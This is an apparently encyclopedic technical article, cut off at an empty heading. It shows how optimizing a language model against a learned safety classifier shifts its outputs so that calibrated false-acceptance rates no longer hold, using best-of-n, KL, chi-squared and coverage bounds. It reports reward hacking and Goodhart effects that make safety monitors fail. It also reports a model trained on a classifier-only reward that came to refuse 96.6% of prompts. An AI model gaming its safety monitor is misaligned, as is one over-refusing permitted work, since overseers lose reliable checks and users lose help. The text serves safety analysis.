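# Performative distribution shift when a system is optimized against a learned classifier

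## What does a classifier's measured error rate promise, and what does optimization change?

Performative distribution shift is a change in data caused by using a predictive model. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In AI safety, the shift arises when developers use a learned classifier to decide whether a system's outputs are acceptable, then train the system to score well on that classifier. The developers measured the classifier's error rate on outputs from before this training, so the rate may not hold for the different outputs the system produces afterward.

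A language model that answers users' prompts is a policy, written π, which is a system that produces random outputs given an input. A second model, the safety classifier, scores each response, together with its prompt, for acceptability. If the score exceeds a threshold, the response reaches the user; otherwise the classifier blocks it. The reference policy, π0, is the language model before any training against the classifier. Developers choose the threshold using calibration data, which are outputs of π0 that human annotators have labelled harmful or acceptable and that were not used to train the classifier.

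*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one such product, a classifier that checks a response as it is written. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. It stops the response when one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

### Three false-acceptance rates

A false acceptance is a harmful output that the classifier accepts. To turn the number of false acceptances into a rate, we have to choose a denominator, and there are three natural choices. Suppose annotators label 10,000 outputs of π0 and find 200 harmful. The classifier accepts 10 of the harmful outputs and 99% of the acceptable ones. The last column of the table shows a different policy that produces harmful outputs ten times as often, while the classifier's error rates on harmful and acceptable outputs stay the same.

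| False acceptances as a share of | π0 (200 harmful in 10,000) | New policy (2,000 harmful in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| all outputs | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| harmful outputs | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| accepted outputs | 0.10% | 1.25% |

Machine learning papers usually report the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful outputs that a classifier accepts. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, certify a rate of this type, the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail lets through. The false-negative rate can stay constant while the harmful share of the accepted responses that users receive rises twelvefold, so a claim about a safety classifier's "error rate" is incomplete unless it specifies the denominator.

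### The static bound

A finite calibration sample with no false acceptances does not prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose developers draw 3,000 independent outputs of π0 and find no false acceptances. If false acceptances made up a share p of all outputs, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. At any higher rate, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no false acceptances, so statisticians call 0.1% a 95% upper bound on the rate.

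When a sample contains no failures, dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a given side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Excluding a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate. When the sample contains failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to bound the probability that a model produces harmful text. One false acceptance in 3,000 outputs would raise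 the upper bound to about 0.16% of all outputs.

The bound also depends on the denominator. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 outputs were harmful and the classifier blocked all 60. The 95% upper bound on false acceptances is then 0.1% of all outputs but 4.9% of harmful outputs, because only 60 trials tested how the classifier handles harmful outputs.

The calculation also requires that the outputs be independent and that developers apply a correction if they use the same sample to choose the threshold. Many near-identical responses to a few prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent outputs. If developers try 20 thresholds on one sample and choose one, they can correct for this by dividing the 5% allowance for error by 20. A clean sample of 3,000 then supports a bound of 0.2% of all outputs. Jawad and colleagues apply the same correction when they choose among a fixed set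 of candidate prompts for a guardrail.

Finally, the outputs the classifier evaluates in use must come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Jawad and colleagues state this as a formal assumption behind their certificates. Kaur rightly lists it as a requirement separate from sample size, because a larger sample reduces uncertainty only about the population it was drawn from.

A classifier's error rate depends on the distribution of inputs it is measured on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how often a classifier wrongly flagged harmless questions. This false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder set written by specialists.

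*HaloGuard 2.0* shows that a classifier can score reasonably well on benchmarks with a rule that fails when the usual pairing of prompts and responses disappears. After a first phase of training, its classifier averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 72.8 on six benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues then tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone had been a good guide to the label. The researchers added a second phase of training to correct the fault.

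Small shifts can also create a lot of extra work. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), when an email filter's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the number of legitimate messages sent to human analysts rises from 500 to 750 a day. This can happen even when nobody is working against the classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) starts from the observation that deployed safety classifiers get worse as user traffic changes.

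### What changes when the policy is optimized

Developers can use the classifier's score to improve the policy. In its simplest training scheme, Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the policy a reward of 1 when the safety classifier judges both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the classifier's probability of "safe" as the reward, so a response that would already pass still gets a larger reward if it scores higher.

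Developers can also select among the policy's outputs without changing its weights. If they resample until a response passes the classifier, the responses they release to a given prompt have the same distribution as π0's accepted responses to that prompt. If they instead draw a hundred responses and release the one with the highest score, that score will usually be near the top of the range, where the calibration data may include few examples.

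Either kind of optimization can change the outputs greatly. When the classifier's verdict was the only reward, the small Qwen model in that experiment went from refusing 12.9% of test prompts to refusing 96.6%. A calibration sample from the original model would therefore have described the trained model very poorly. This is not an example of rising false acceptances, since refusals are safe and a separate judge model rated 99.7% of the responses safe.

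The labelling rule, by contrast, does not change, because whether a given response to a given prompt is harmful does not depend on which policy wrote it. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the true label of each input stays the same. Here the classifier's input is the prompt together with the response. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study the same structure in protein engineering. An engineer fits a model to laboratory measurements of some proteins and uses it to propose new ones. The proposed proteins differ from the measured ones, but each sequence has the same properties whoever proposes it. They call this feedback covariate shift because the earlier data helped to choose the new inputs. The bank loan is different because the interest rate changes the outcome for the same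 customer.

Covariate shift has a convenient description in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an output is under the new policy than under the reference policy:

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π0(y | x)

where x is the prompt and y the response. For language models developers can compute it, because each model assigns a probability to every token and the product of these is the probability of the response. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use such ratios to retrain a reward model, a learned scorer of how much people would like a response. As long as users send the same mix of prompts, the ratio also links the old error rate to the new one. The false-acceptance rate under π, as a share of all outputs, equals the average over outputs of π0 of w(x, y) for each false acceptance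 and 0 for everything else.

Training can make a correct static bound fail. Suppose π0 produces a certain kind of harmful response once in 10,000 outputs, and the classifier gives it a high score. A calibration sample of 3,000 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no such response, and the resulting bound on false acceptances, 0.1% of all outputs, will be correct for π0. If training then makes that kind of response 500 times more likely, false acceptances will make up 5% of all outputs, even though the classifier, its threshold and every label are unchanged.

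Unlike ordinary drift, training against a score pushes responses toward higher scores. Correct and mistaken high scores earn the same reward, so training can make both more common. Whether false acceptances rise depends on which high-scoring responses are easiest for the policy to learn. For the Qwen model trained with the classifier-only reward, these were refusals.

More data from π0 would not solve this problem, as Ackermann and colleagues point out for training the reward model. Even with unlimited data from π0, the reward model that fits π0 best is generally not the best one for a later policy, because a model of limited form must trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and training favors the inputs in its data.

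### The distribution map and performative risk

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) write θ for the parameters of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when that model is in use. They call the rule that takes θ to D(θ) the distribution map. In the running case, θ stands for the classifier, including its threshold, and D(θ) is the distribution of prompts, responses and true labels after developers have trained a policy against the classifier.

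Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, write Risk(θ, Q) for the expected loss of classifier θ on a distribution Q. If the loss is 1 for a false acceptance and 0 otherwise, the risk is simply the false-acceptance rate as a share of all outputs. (A loss for training the classifier would also have to count acceptable outputs that it blocks, since a classifier that blocks everything makes no false acceptances.) Calibration on the reference policy measures Risk(θ, D0), with D0 the distribution that π0 produces. After optimization the relevant quantity is the performative risk, the loss of a classifier on the distribution that its own use brings about:

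PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), the same classifier θ evaluates the outputs and influences their distribution. These two roles can also be given to different classifiers. Risk(θ′, D(θ)) is the loss of classifier θ′ on outputs of a policy that developers trained against θ, which Perdomo and colleagues call the decoupled performative risk.

Evaluators use this separation in practice. After training a policy against its own classifier, the Qwen team graded the policy with a separate classifier, WildGuard, and a larger language model instead. When the reward also covered helpfulness and discouraged refusals, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the policy's responses safe and the larger model rated 86.5% safe. The two judges had already disagreed about the original model, so the gap does not measure damage from optimization. It does show that a second automatic judge cannot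 measure the performative risk, which requires true labels.

Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model twice leads to the same distribution, D(θ), both times. For a safety classifier, the map from θ to D(θ) therefore includes the starting policy, the training prompts, the algorithm and the amount of training, and changing any of them gives a new map. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this assumption by mixing D(θ) with a distribution that drifts for outside reasons, such as changes in what users ask about.

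### One round of optimization, or a loop

In one round of optimization, developers train or select a policy against a fixed classifier, then deploy it. The difference between Risk(θ, D(θ)) and the error rate they measured on π0 is then the main concern.

In a loop, developers repeatedly collect labels on the new policy's outputs, retrain the classifier, and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies four such rounds, with a reward model in place of the classifier. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a related loop in which a learned scorer rates a model's proposals. From time to time, the system carries out some of the highest-rated proposals and adds the real outcomes to the scorer's records.

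Repeatedly retraining the classifier does not remove the gap between the outputs it is tested on and the outputs users receive. If developers retrain it on outputs of the current policy, D(θ1), and obtain a new classifier θ2, a fresh test on those outputs measures Risk(θ2, D(θ1)). Once they train the policy against θ2, users receive outputs from D(θ2), which the test did not cover. This gap is harmless only if the distribution has nearly stopped changing, as it does when the process reaches performative stability, where retraining leaves the classifier unchanged.

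### When the classifier stands in for a specification

Some safety proposals use a learned classifier to help specify what counts as safe, as well as to filter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a programme in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification, using a mathematical model of the system's environment. Because words such as "harm" are hard to define formally, one option it considers is a specification in formal logic that uses neural networks to represent these terms, with their meaning learned from data.

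When a learned classifier is the specification, a proof that a system meets it shows that the classifier will accept every output. The remaining probability of harm is the fraction of those accepted outputs that are harmful. The relevant fraction is the one for the deployed policy, which developers may well have optimized against the same classifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the general point with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and concludes that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimization.

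Errors also accumulate over time. The same work notes that if a model of the environment is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same bound applies to a classifier if, at every step and whatever happened earlier, at most a fraction ε of the outputs it accepts are false acceptances. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed probability is about 90% if ε is 0.1%, but only 0.6% if ε is 5%.

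## How far can the error rate rise for a given amount of optimization?

A clean sample of 3,000 outputs bounds false acceptances at 0.1% of all outputs, but only for π0. To extend that bound to an optimized policy π, developers need to know how far optimization has moved it from π0. The probability of a false acceptance is p under π0 and q under π, with the same mix of prompts.

Since q weights each false acceptance of π0 by its likelihood ratio w, q can be much larger than p only if w is large on the false acceptances. Developers usually cannot check this, because they have few or no false acceptances to examine. But they can often measure how large w is overall, and each way of measuring it gives an upper bound on q. For the same policy, these bounds can range from 9.5% to 95%.

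### Best-of-100 selection as a test case

Releasing the highest-scoring of n responses from π0, known as best-of-n selection, is a convenient test case because we can write down the likelihood ratio exactly. Give each response a rank u, the share of π0's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a single response from π0 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of 100 responses has a rank below u only if all 100 do, which happens with probability u^100. Differentiating gives the likelihood ratio:

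w = 100 u^99

A response at the top of the ranking becomes 100 times as probable. A response that scores better than 95% of the others becomes somewhat less probable (w = 0.62), and the probability of a median response falls almost to zero.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument to derive the exact distribution of the selected response. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the analysis from KL divergence to several other measures of distance. The resulting formulas depend only on n, so they apply to any classifier, regardless of its accuracy.

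### Four upper bounds

**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A false acceptance is an event, so

q ≤ p + TV

For best-of-100, w exceeds 1 when u is above 100^(−1/99), or 0.9545. Responses in this top 4.55% of the ranking make up 99.05% of the responses released after selection. The total variation distance is the difference between these two percentages, or 0.945. With p = 0.1%, the bound on q is therefore about 95%, only slightly tighter than the trivial bound of 100%.

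**KL divergence** is the average logarithm of w under the new policy. Under best-of-100 selection the average of log u is −1/100, so the KL divergence is

log 100 + 99 × (−1/100) = log n − (n − 1)/n = 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.615

with natural logarithms. To get from here to q, we use the data-processing inequality, which states that merging outcomes cannot increase a divergence. We merge all outputs into two groups, false acceptances and everything else. The KL divergence between the two-group distributions can then be at most 3.615:

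q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 3.615

Trying q = 0.62 with p = 0.001 gives 3.986 − 0.367 = 3.619, almost exactly the limit. The bound is about 62%. (A common shortcut, Pinsker's inequality, limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence. Here that is 1.34, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.)

**Chi-squared divergence** is the average of (w − 1)² under π0. Since w averages 1 under π0, this equals the average of w², minus 1. For best-of-n the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so the chi-squared divergence is

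n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = 10,000/199 − 1 = 50.25 − 1 = 49.25

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product of two quantities to the square root of the product of their average squares. One quantity is w. The other is 1 for a false acceptance and 0 otherwise, and its average square is p. So

q ≤ √((1 + χ²) p) = √(50.25 × 0.001) = 0.224

or about 22%.

**A cap on the likelihood ratio** gives the simplest bound. If w never exceeds W, then q ≤ Wp. Best-of-100 has W = 100, which gives 10%. We can do slightly better by going back to the selection itself. It can release a false acceptance only if at least one of the 100 draws was a false acceptance, so

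q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

This figure also holds when false acceptances are more common on some prompts than on others, since unevenness can only lower the average.

The table compares the four and adds a case in which false acceptances are far rarer under π0. The last column works backward from a desired limit of 1% on q.

| Known about the shift | Value for best-of-100 | Bound on q if p = 0.1% | Bound on q if p = one in a million | p required for q ≤ 1% |
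|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.945 | 95% | 95% | impossible |
| KL divergence | 3.615 | 62% | 31% | about 10^−159 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49.25 | 22% | 0.71% | about 2 in a million |
| Selection from 100 draws | w ≤ 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | about 1 in 10,000 |

To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, developers would need about 30,000 outputs of π0 without a false acceptance if they used the selection bound, and about 1.5 million if they used the chi-squared bound. No sample could be large enough for the KL bound.

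The four bounds are all correct for best-of-100. They differ because each one also covers every other policy with the same value of its divergence. For instance, a policy could make every false acceptance 620 times as probable and everything else about 0.38 times as probable. Its KL divergence would be about 3.6, the same as for best-of-100, but 62% of its outputs would be false acceptances. The KL divergence alone cannot rule out this policy. A cap of 100 on w rules it out, as does the chi-squared divergence, which would be about 384 for this policy.

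Mroueh also gives a formula for the Rényi divergences, a family that connects these measures. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 corresponds to chi-squared, and infinite order corresponds to the cap. At order 5, Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a bound of 11.5% in our example, close to the 10% from the cap.

### How close the true rate comes to the bound

With best-of-100, q reaches 9.5% only if the classifier scores every false acceptance above every other output. If false acceptances are spread evenly over the ranking, q stays at 0.1%. If they are spread evenly within the top tenth, q is about 1%. If they all lie in the bottom half, selection practically eliminates them. The amount of optimization therefore limits how high q can rise, and the ordering of the scores near the top determines how close q comes to that limit.

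Ties also reduce the shift. Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had often treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes, because the better output can at most double in probability. The formula is much closer for long text. If no single response has a probability above δ, and no two have the same score, it overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and δ of one in a million, that is about 0.02.

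Developers who use only the classifier's verdict, and ignore its score, treat all accepted responses as tied. Suppose they use the classifier that accepts 9,712 of 10,000 outputs, including 10 false acceptances, and release the first response that passes. If the acceptance rate is the same for every prompt, no response becomes more than 1/0.9712 = 1.03 times as probable, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 0.100% to 0.103%. Releasing the top-scoring response out of 100 could raise it to 9.5%.

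### Why a KL budget gives little control over rare errors

Developers often limit KL divergence when they train a policy, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward. It would be natural to treat a small KL divergence as evidence that the measured error rate still roughly holds. For rare errors this is mistaken. A slightly looser version of the KL bound shows why:

q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p)

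The bound depends on the classifier's measured error rate, p, only through a logarithm. Reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles log(1/p), which only halves the bound.

The KL bound is weak even for very mild optimization. Best-of-2 selection, which has a KL divergence of at most 0.193, can at most double a false-acceptance rate, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the KL bound allows a rate of up to 6.1%. To guarantee that a rate of 0.1% stays below 1%, the KL divergence would have to be under about 0.014.

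*The Coverage Principle* offers a more informative quantity. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile, which in our notation is the share of π's outputs that are at least N times more probable under π than under π0. They use it to study how well a pre-trained model covers good responses, but the same quantity limits how far errors can rise. KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of w, while the coverage profile describes its whole distribution, including the extreme values. The two are related by

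coverage(N) ≤ KL / log(N/e)

for N above e (2.718). With a KL divergence of 3.615 and N = 1,000, this allows 61% of outputs to be at least a thousand times more probable than before. Under best-of-100 selection the actual share is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that their inequality is tight for a worst-case pair of models, so better mathematics would not rescue the KL budget.

The KL bound on the error rate rises with the length of a response, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and at that divergence the bound allows our 0.1% error rate to rise to about 80%. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence of trained models grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length.

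We can turn the coverage profile into a bound on q by dividing the false acceptances into two groups. Those with w below N contribute at most Np. Those with w of N or more contribute at most coverage(N). So

q ≤ Np + coverage(N)

Developers who can compute both models' probabilities can estimate coverage(N) without new labels. Suppose p is below 0.03%, based on 10,000 clean outputs of π0, and none of 3,000 outputs drawn from π has a likelihood ratio of 10 or more, which implies that at most 0.1% of π's outputs do. Then q is at most 10 × 0.03% + 0.1% = 0.4%, with 90% confidence after allowing for sampling error in both bounds. This method works only if optimization has been mild.

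The available bound also depends on the form of the penalty. The penalty weight is η, and a smaller η means stronger optimization against the classifier. With a KL penalty, the best policy increases an output's probability exponentially in its score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.1, w can reach e^10, or about 22,000, for rare outputs with high scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a chi-squared penalty, under which w grows only linearly with the score. Its formula limits w to 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 at the same η, so a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 1.1%. The same η need not give the same amount of useful optimization under the two penalties, so the smaller limit doesn't prove that the chi-squared penalty is better overall.

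KL penalties can fail more severely when the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The penalty can fail to prevent this because moving a small share s of the policy's probability onto outputs that had probability p adds only about s × log(s/p) to the KL divergence. If the error in the reward on these outputs grows faster than log(1/p) as p shrinks, the policy can keep increasing its reward, net of the penalty, by moving to rarer outputs. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty increases true utility, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested were consistent with light tails. A classifier score between 0 and 1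 keeps the reward bounded, but using the log-odds of that score as the reward removes the bound.

### The reward-shift bound

The bounds so far treat an error as something that either happens or does not. Reward models produce graded scores, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, extend the chi-squared argument to this case. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a policy against a reward model learned from people's preferences. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

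|average reward-model error under π| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training data)

C = √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy's data from the reward model's training data. The coefficient C measures the policy's distance from that data. If the policy has not moved, C is 1. Under best-of-100 selection it is √50.25, or 7.1. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 could then overrate the selected responses by as much as 0.35 on average.

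This worst case is nearly attainable. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on 1% of π0's responses, which it overrates by 0.5. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. If those responses all score above the rest, best-of-100 will release one of them 63% of the time, so the average error will be 0.32.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the growth with n is real. For every n, there are cases in which the true reward of best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy's by roughly √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm that uses the reward model and π0 has, in the worst case, a shortfall of at least a quarter of the root-mean-square error times the square root of 1 + χ² for the comparison policy. So developers who know only the average squared error on π0's outputs cannot get a bound of a fundamentally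 different form.

Prompts can shift as well as responses, and Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a response coefficient. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of the prompts in the training data but 40% of those in deployment. The average squared ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency is 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (2/3)² = 2, so the prompt coefficient is √2. With best-of-100 selection, this prompt shift raises the total coefficient from 7.1 to 10.0.

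The bound is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. First, π must never produce anything that was impossible under the training distribution, or C becomes infinite. Language models normally give every sequence some probability, but common sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens can break this condition. Second, the bound depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward, and developers cannot directly observe that error from people's choices between pairs of responses.

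Tang and colleagues separate this reward-shift error from the sampling error that comes from testing a policy on a limited number of prompts and responses. Collecting more test responses reduces the sampling error but not the reward-shift error if the same reward model grades them. To reduce the reward-shift error, developers need a more accurate reward model or training data closer to what the optimized policy produces.

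### Effective sample size

Developers can also estimate q directly by weighting each calibration output by its likelihood ratio. The estimate is correct on average, but it may depend on very few outputs. The effective sample size is the number of outputs drawn directly from π that would give roughly the same precision. The usual approximation divides the number of calibration outputs by the average of w²:

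10,000 / 50.25 = 199

After best-of-100 selection, 10,000 calibration outputs have an effective sample size of about 199, because nearly all the weight lies at the top of the ranking. The 100 highest-scoring outputs carry 63% of the weight, and the top 500 carry 99.4%. Each of the other 9,500 takes just as much work to label, but together they carry only 0.6%.

A clean sample of 10,000 gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the false-acceptance rate of π0. A clean sample of 199, the effective sample size under best-of-100 selection, would give a bound of only 1.5%. The 1.5% figure is a rough guide, because effective sample size compares variances, and a weighted average of rare events does not behave like a simple count. The selection bound is rigorous, and it implies that if p is at most 0.03%, then q is at most 3.0%. Best-of-100 selection therefore makes the guarantee from 10,000 outputs about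 50 times weaker by the rough estimate and 100 times weaker by the selection bound.

Some guarantees weaken even faster. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyzes choosing a threshold from a fixed list using weighted calibration data. With 10,000 outputs, 100 candidate thresholds and no shift, the expected loss can exceed its target by at most 0.018. This allowance grows in proportion to the cap on the weight w. With a cap of 100 it becomes 1.8, which makes the guarantee uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Restoring the original allowance would take 10,000 times as many calibration outputs. The bound is so loose because it depends only on how large a weight could be, not on how large the weights usually are. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead bases its allowance on the observed weights.

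The overall effective sample size can also be a poor predictor of how many labelled examples are needed. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer a minimum share of questions while limiting the share of their answers that are wrong. In one family of simulations, the number of labelled examples required had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights of accepted outputs, but only 0.03 with the overall effective sample size. Large weights on outputs that the classifier blocks don't make an estimate about the accepted outputs less accurate.

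Knowing the weights also makes a great difference. Across 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues could issue a certificate in 583 when they used the true weights, but in only 8 when they estimated them. None of these certificates was wrong. Developers of language models can use the true weights if they can compute the probability of a response under both policies.

### Distributionally robust bounds

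Developers can try to prepare for all shifts up to a certain size instead of correcting for one particular shift. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from ranked calibration scores so that an error rate holds at any sample size if new data resemble the calibration data. Ordinary conformal calibration can fail under modest shifts. When the researchers reweighted the test data from nine regression datasets along its main direction of variation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time often contained it less frequently than that.

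Their remedy is to choose a divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, and a radius ρ, then set the threshold for the worst distribution within that radius of the calibration distribution. Finding the worst case reduces to the two-group calculation we used for the KL bound. For each error rate p on the calibration data, the calculation gives the highest error rate q that any distribution within the radius could have. Developers choose the threshold at which this worst-case q equals their target. For total variation, the guaranteed success rate falls by exactly the radius, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes.

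If the true divergence is no larger than ρ, the error rate meets the target, apart from a small correction that shrinks as the calibration sample grows. If the true divergence is larger, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, if developers use the chi-squared divergence of best-of-10 selection to guarantee an error rate of 1%, and someone then runs best-of-100, the worst-case rate rises to about 3%.

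All of this depends on the radius ρ, which Cauchois and colleagues estimate from the calibration data. They look for subsets of the data, above some minimum size, on which the predictor does badly, and choose ρ to protect against future data concentrated on such a subset. They describe the method as heuristic. It is reasonable if future data vary in roughly the same ways as past data, but we have no reason to expect this when a policy is optimized. Restricting the data to a tenth corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most 10, while best-of-100 selection reaches 100 and training can produce much larger ratios. Optimization also shifts the distribution toward high scores, and the calibration data may contain no examples of the errors that occur there.

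The radius must therefore come from the optimized policy itself. If developers can compute probabilities under both models, they can estimate the KL divergence by drawing responses from π and averaging log w. But a new threshold changes the classifier, and training against the new classifier produces a different policy with a different radius. In the notation of performative prediction, the radius has to cover D(θ) for the classifier that developers finally deploy. Best-of-n selection avoids this circularity because its likelihood ratio is at most n for any classifier. For a trained policy, developers need either a limit that holds for every policy the training could produce or to measure the radius again after training.

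A correct radius may still be too large to be useful. To guarantee a false-acceptance rate of 1% for every policy within the chi-squared radius of best-of-100, the threshold must have a false-acceptance rate of about two in a million on π0's outputs. A calibration sample of 10,000 is too small to identify such a threshold, so the procedure would have to block everything. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar limit for image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs. Ordinary conformal calibration failed under every shift. Robust methods with a preset allowance for shift did better, but all deteriorated as the corruption became more severe. The most robust method kept its full guarantee across all three types of corruption only at severity levels 1 and 2.

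### Other denominators

Every bound on q above is a share of all outputs. Dividing it by the policy's acceptance rate gives a bound as a share of accepted outputs. If q is at most 9.5% and the classifier accepts at least 95% of π's outputs, at most 10% of accepted outputs are false acceptances. Developers can measure the acceptance rate without labels by running the classifier on new outputs.

The false-negative rate, or miss rate, equals q divided by the share of π's outputs that are harmful. An upper limit on q does not limit this rate, because that share can also shrink.

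Best-of-100 selection is an extreme example. The earlier classifier blocks 190 of 200 harmful outputs, a miss rate of 5%, and accepts 97% of outputs overall. If the acceptance rate is again the same for every prompt, selection releases a blocked response only when all 100 draws are blocked, which essentially never happens. Any harmful response it releases must therefore be one the classifier accepts, so the miss rate rises from 5% to practically 100%. Meanwhile, q could be anywhere between almost zero and 9.5%, so a policy can become much safer overall even as its miss rate rises twentyfold.

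Applying the KL bound to the harmful outputs alone does not help either. The KL divergence within that group can be as large as the total divided by the group's share of π's outputs. If 1% of the outputs are harmful, a total of 3.6 allows a divergence of 360 within the group, which is far too large for a useful bound. To limit the miss rate, developers would need a lower bound on how often π produces harmful outputs, but successful safety training pushes that frequency toward zero.

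## Does a classifier score still mean the same thing after optimization?

The calibration curve gives the probability that an output of π0 with a given score is harmful, which might be 1% at a score of 0.8. Divergence bounds don't use this curve and are instead based on the worst possible placement of harmful outputs in the ranking. If the curve stays the same after optimization, developers can improve on these bounds by predicting the new error rate from their old labels. The curve stays exactly the same under an idealized form of optimization, but it may change in real training.

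### The KL-penalized optimum

Take a single prompt, and let s(y) be the classifier's score for response y. Developers who train with a KL penalty look for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = (average of s(y) under π) − η × KL(π, π0)

To find it, define a new policy

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(s(y)/η) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(s(y)/η) under π0, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = η log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + η log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms in π0 cancel and leave

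J(π) = η log Z − η × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of π0. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which π0 is the prior and exp(s(y)/η) is the evidence.

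The likelihood ratio, exp(s(y)/η)/Z, depends on the response only through its score. If a harmful response and an acceptable one have the same score, tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The harmful share at that score therefore stays the same, and the new false-acceptance rate, as a share of all outputs, is the old calibration curve averaged over the new scores:

q = sum over accepted scores t of (share of π*'s outputs at t) × (harmful share at t under π0)

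Best-of-n selection has the same property, because its likelihood ratio depends only on a response's rank. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by averaging the calibration curve with weight n u^(n−1), where u is the rank. At n = 64, 47% of the weight falls on the top 1% of the ranking.

### An example with three score bands

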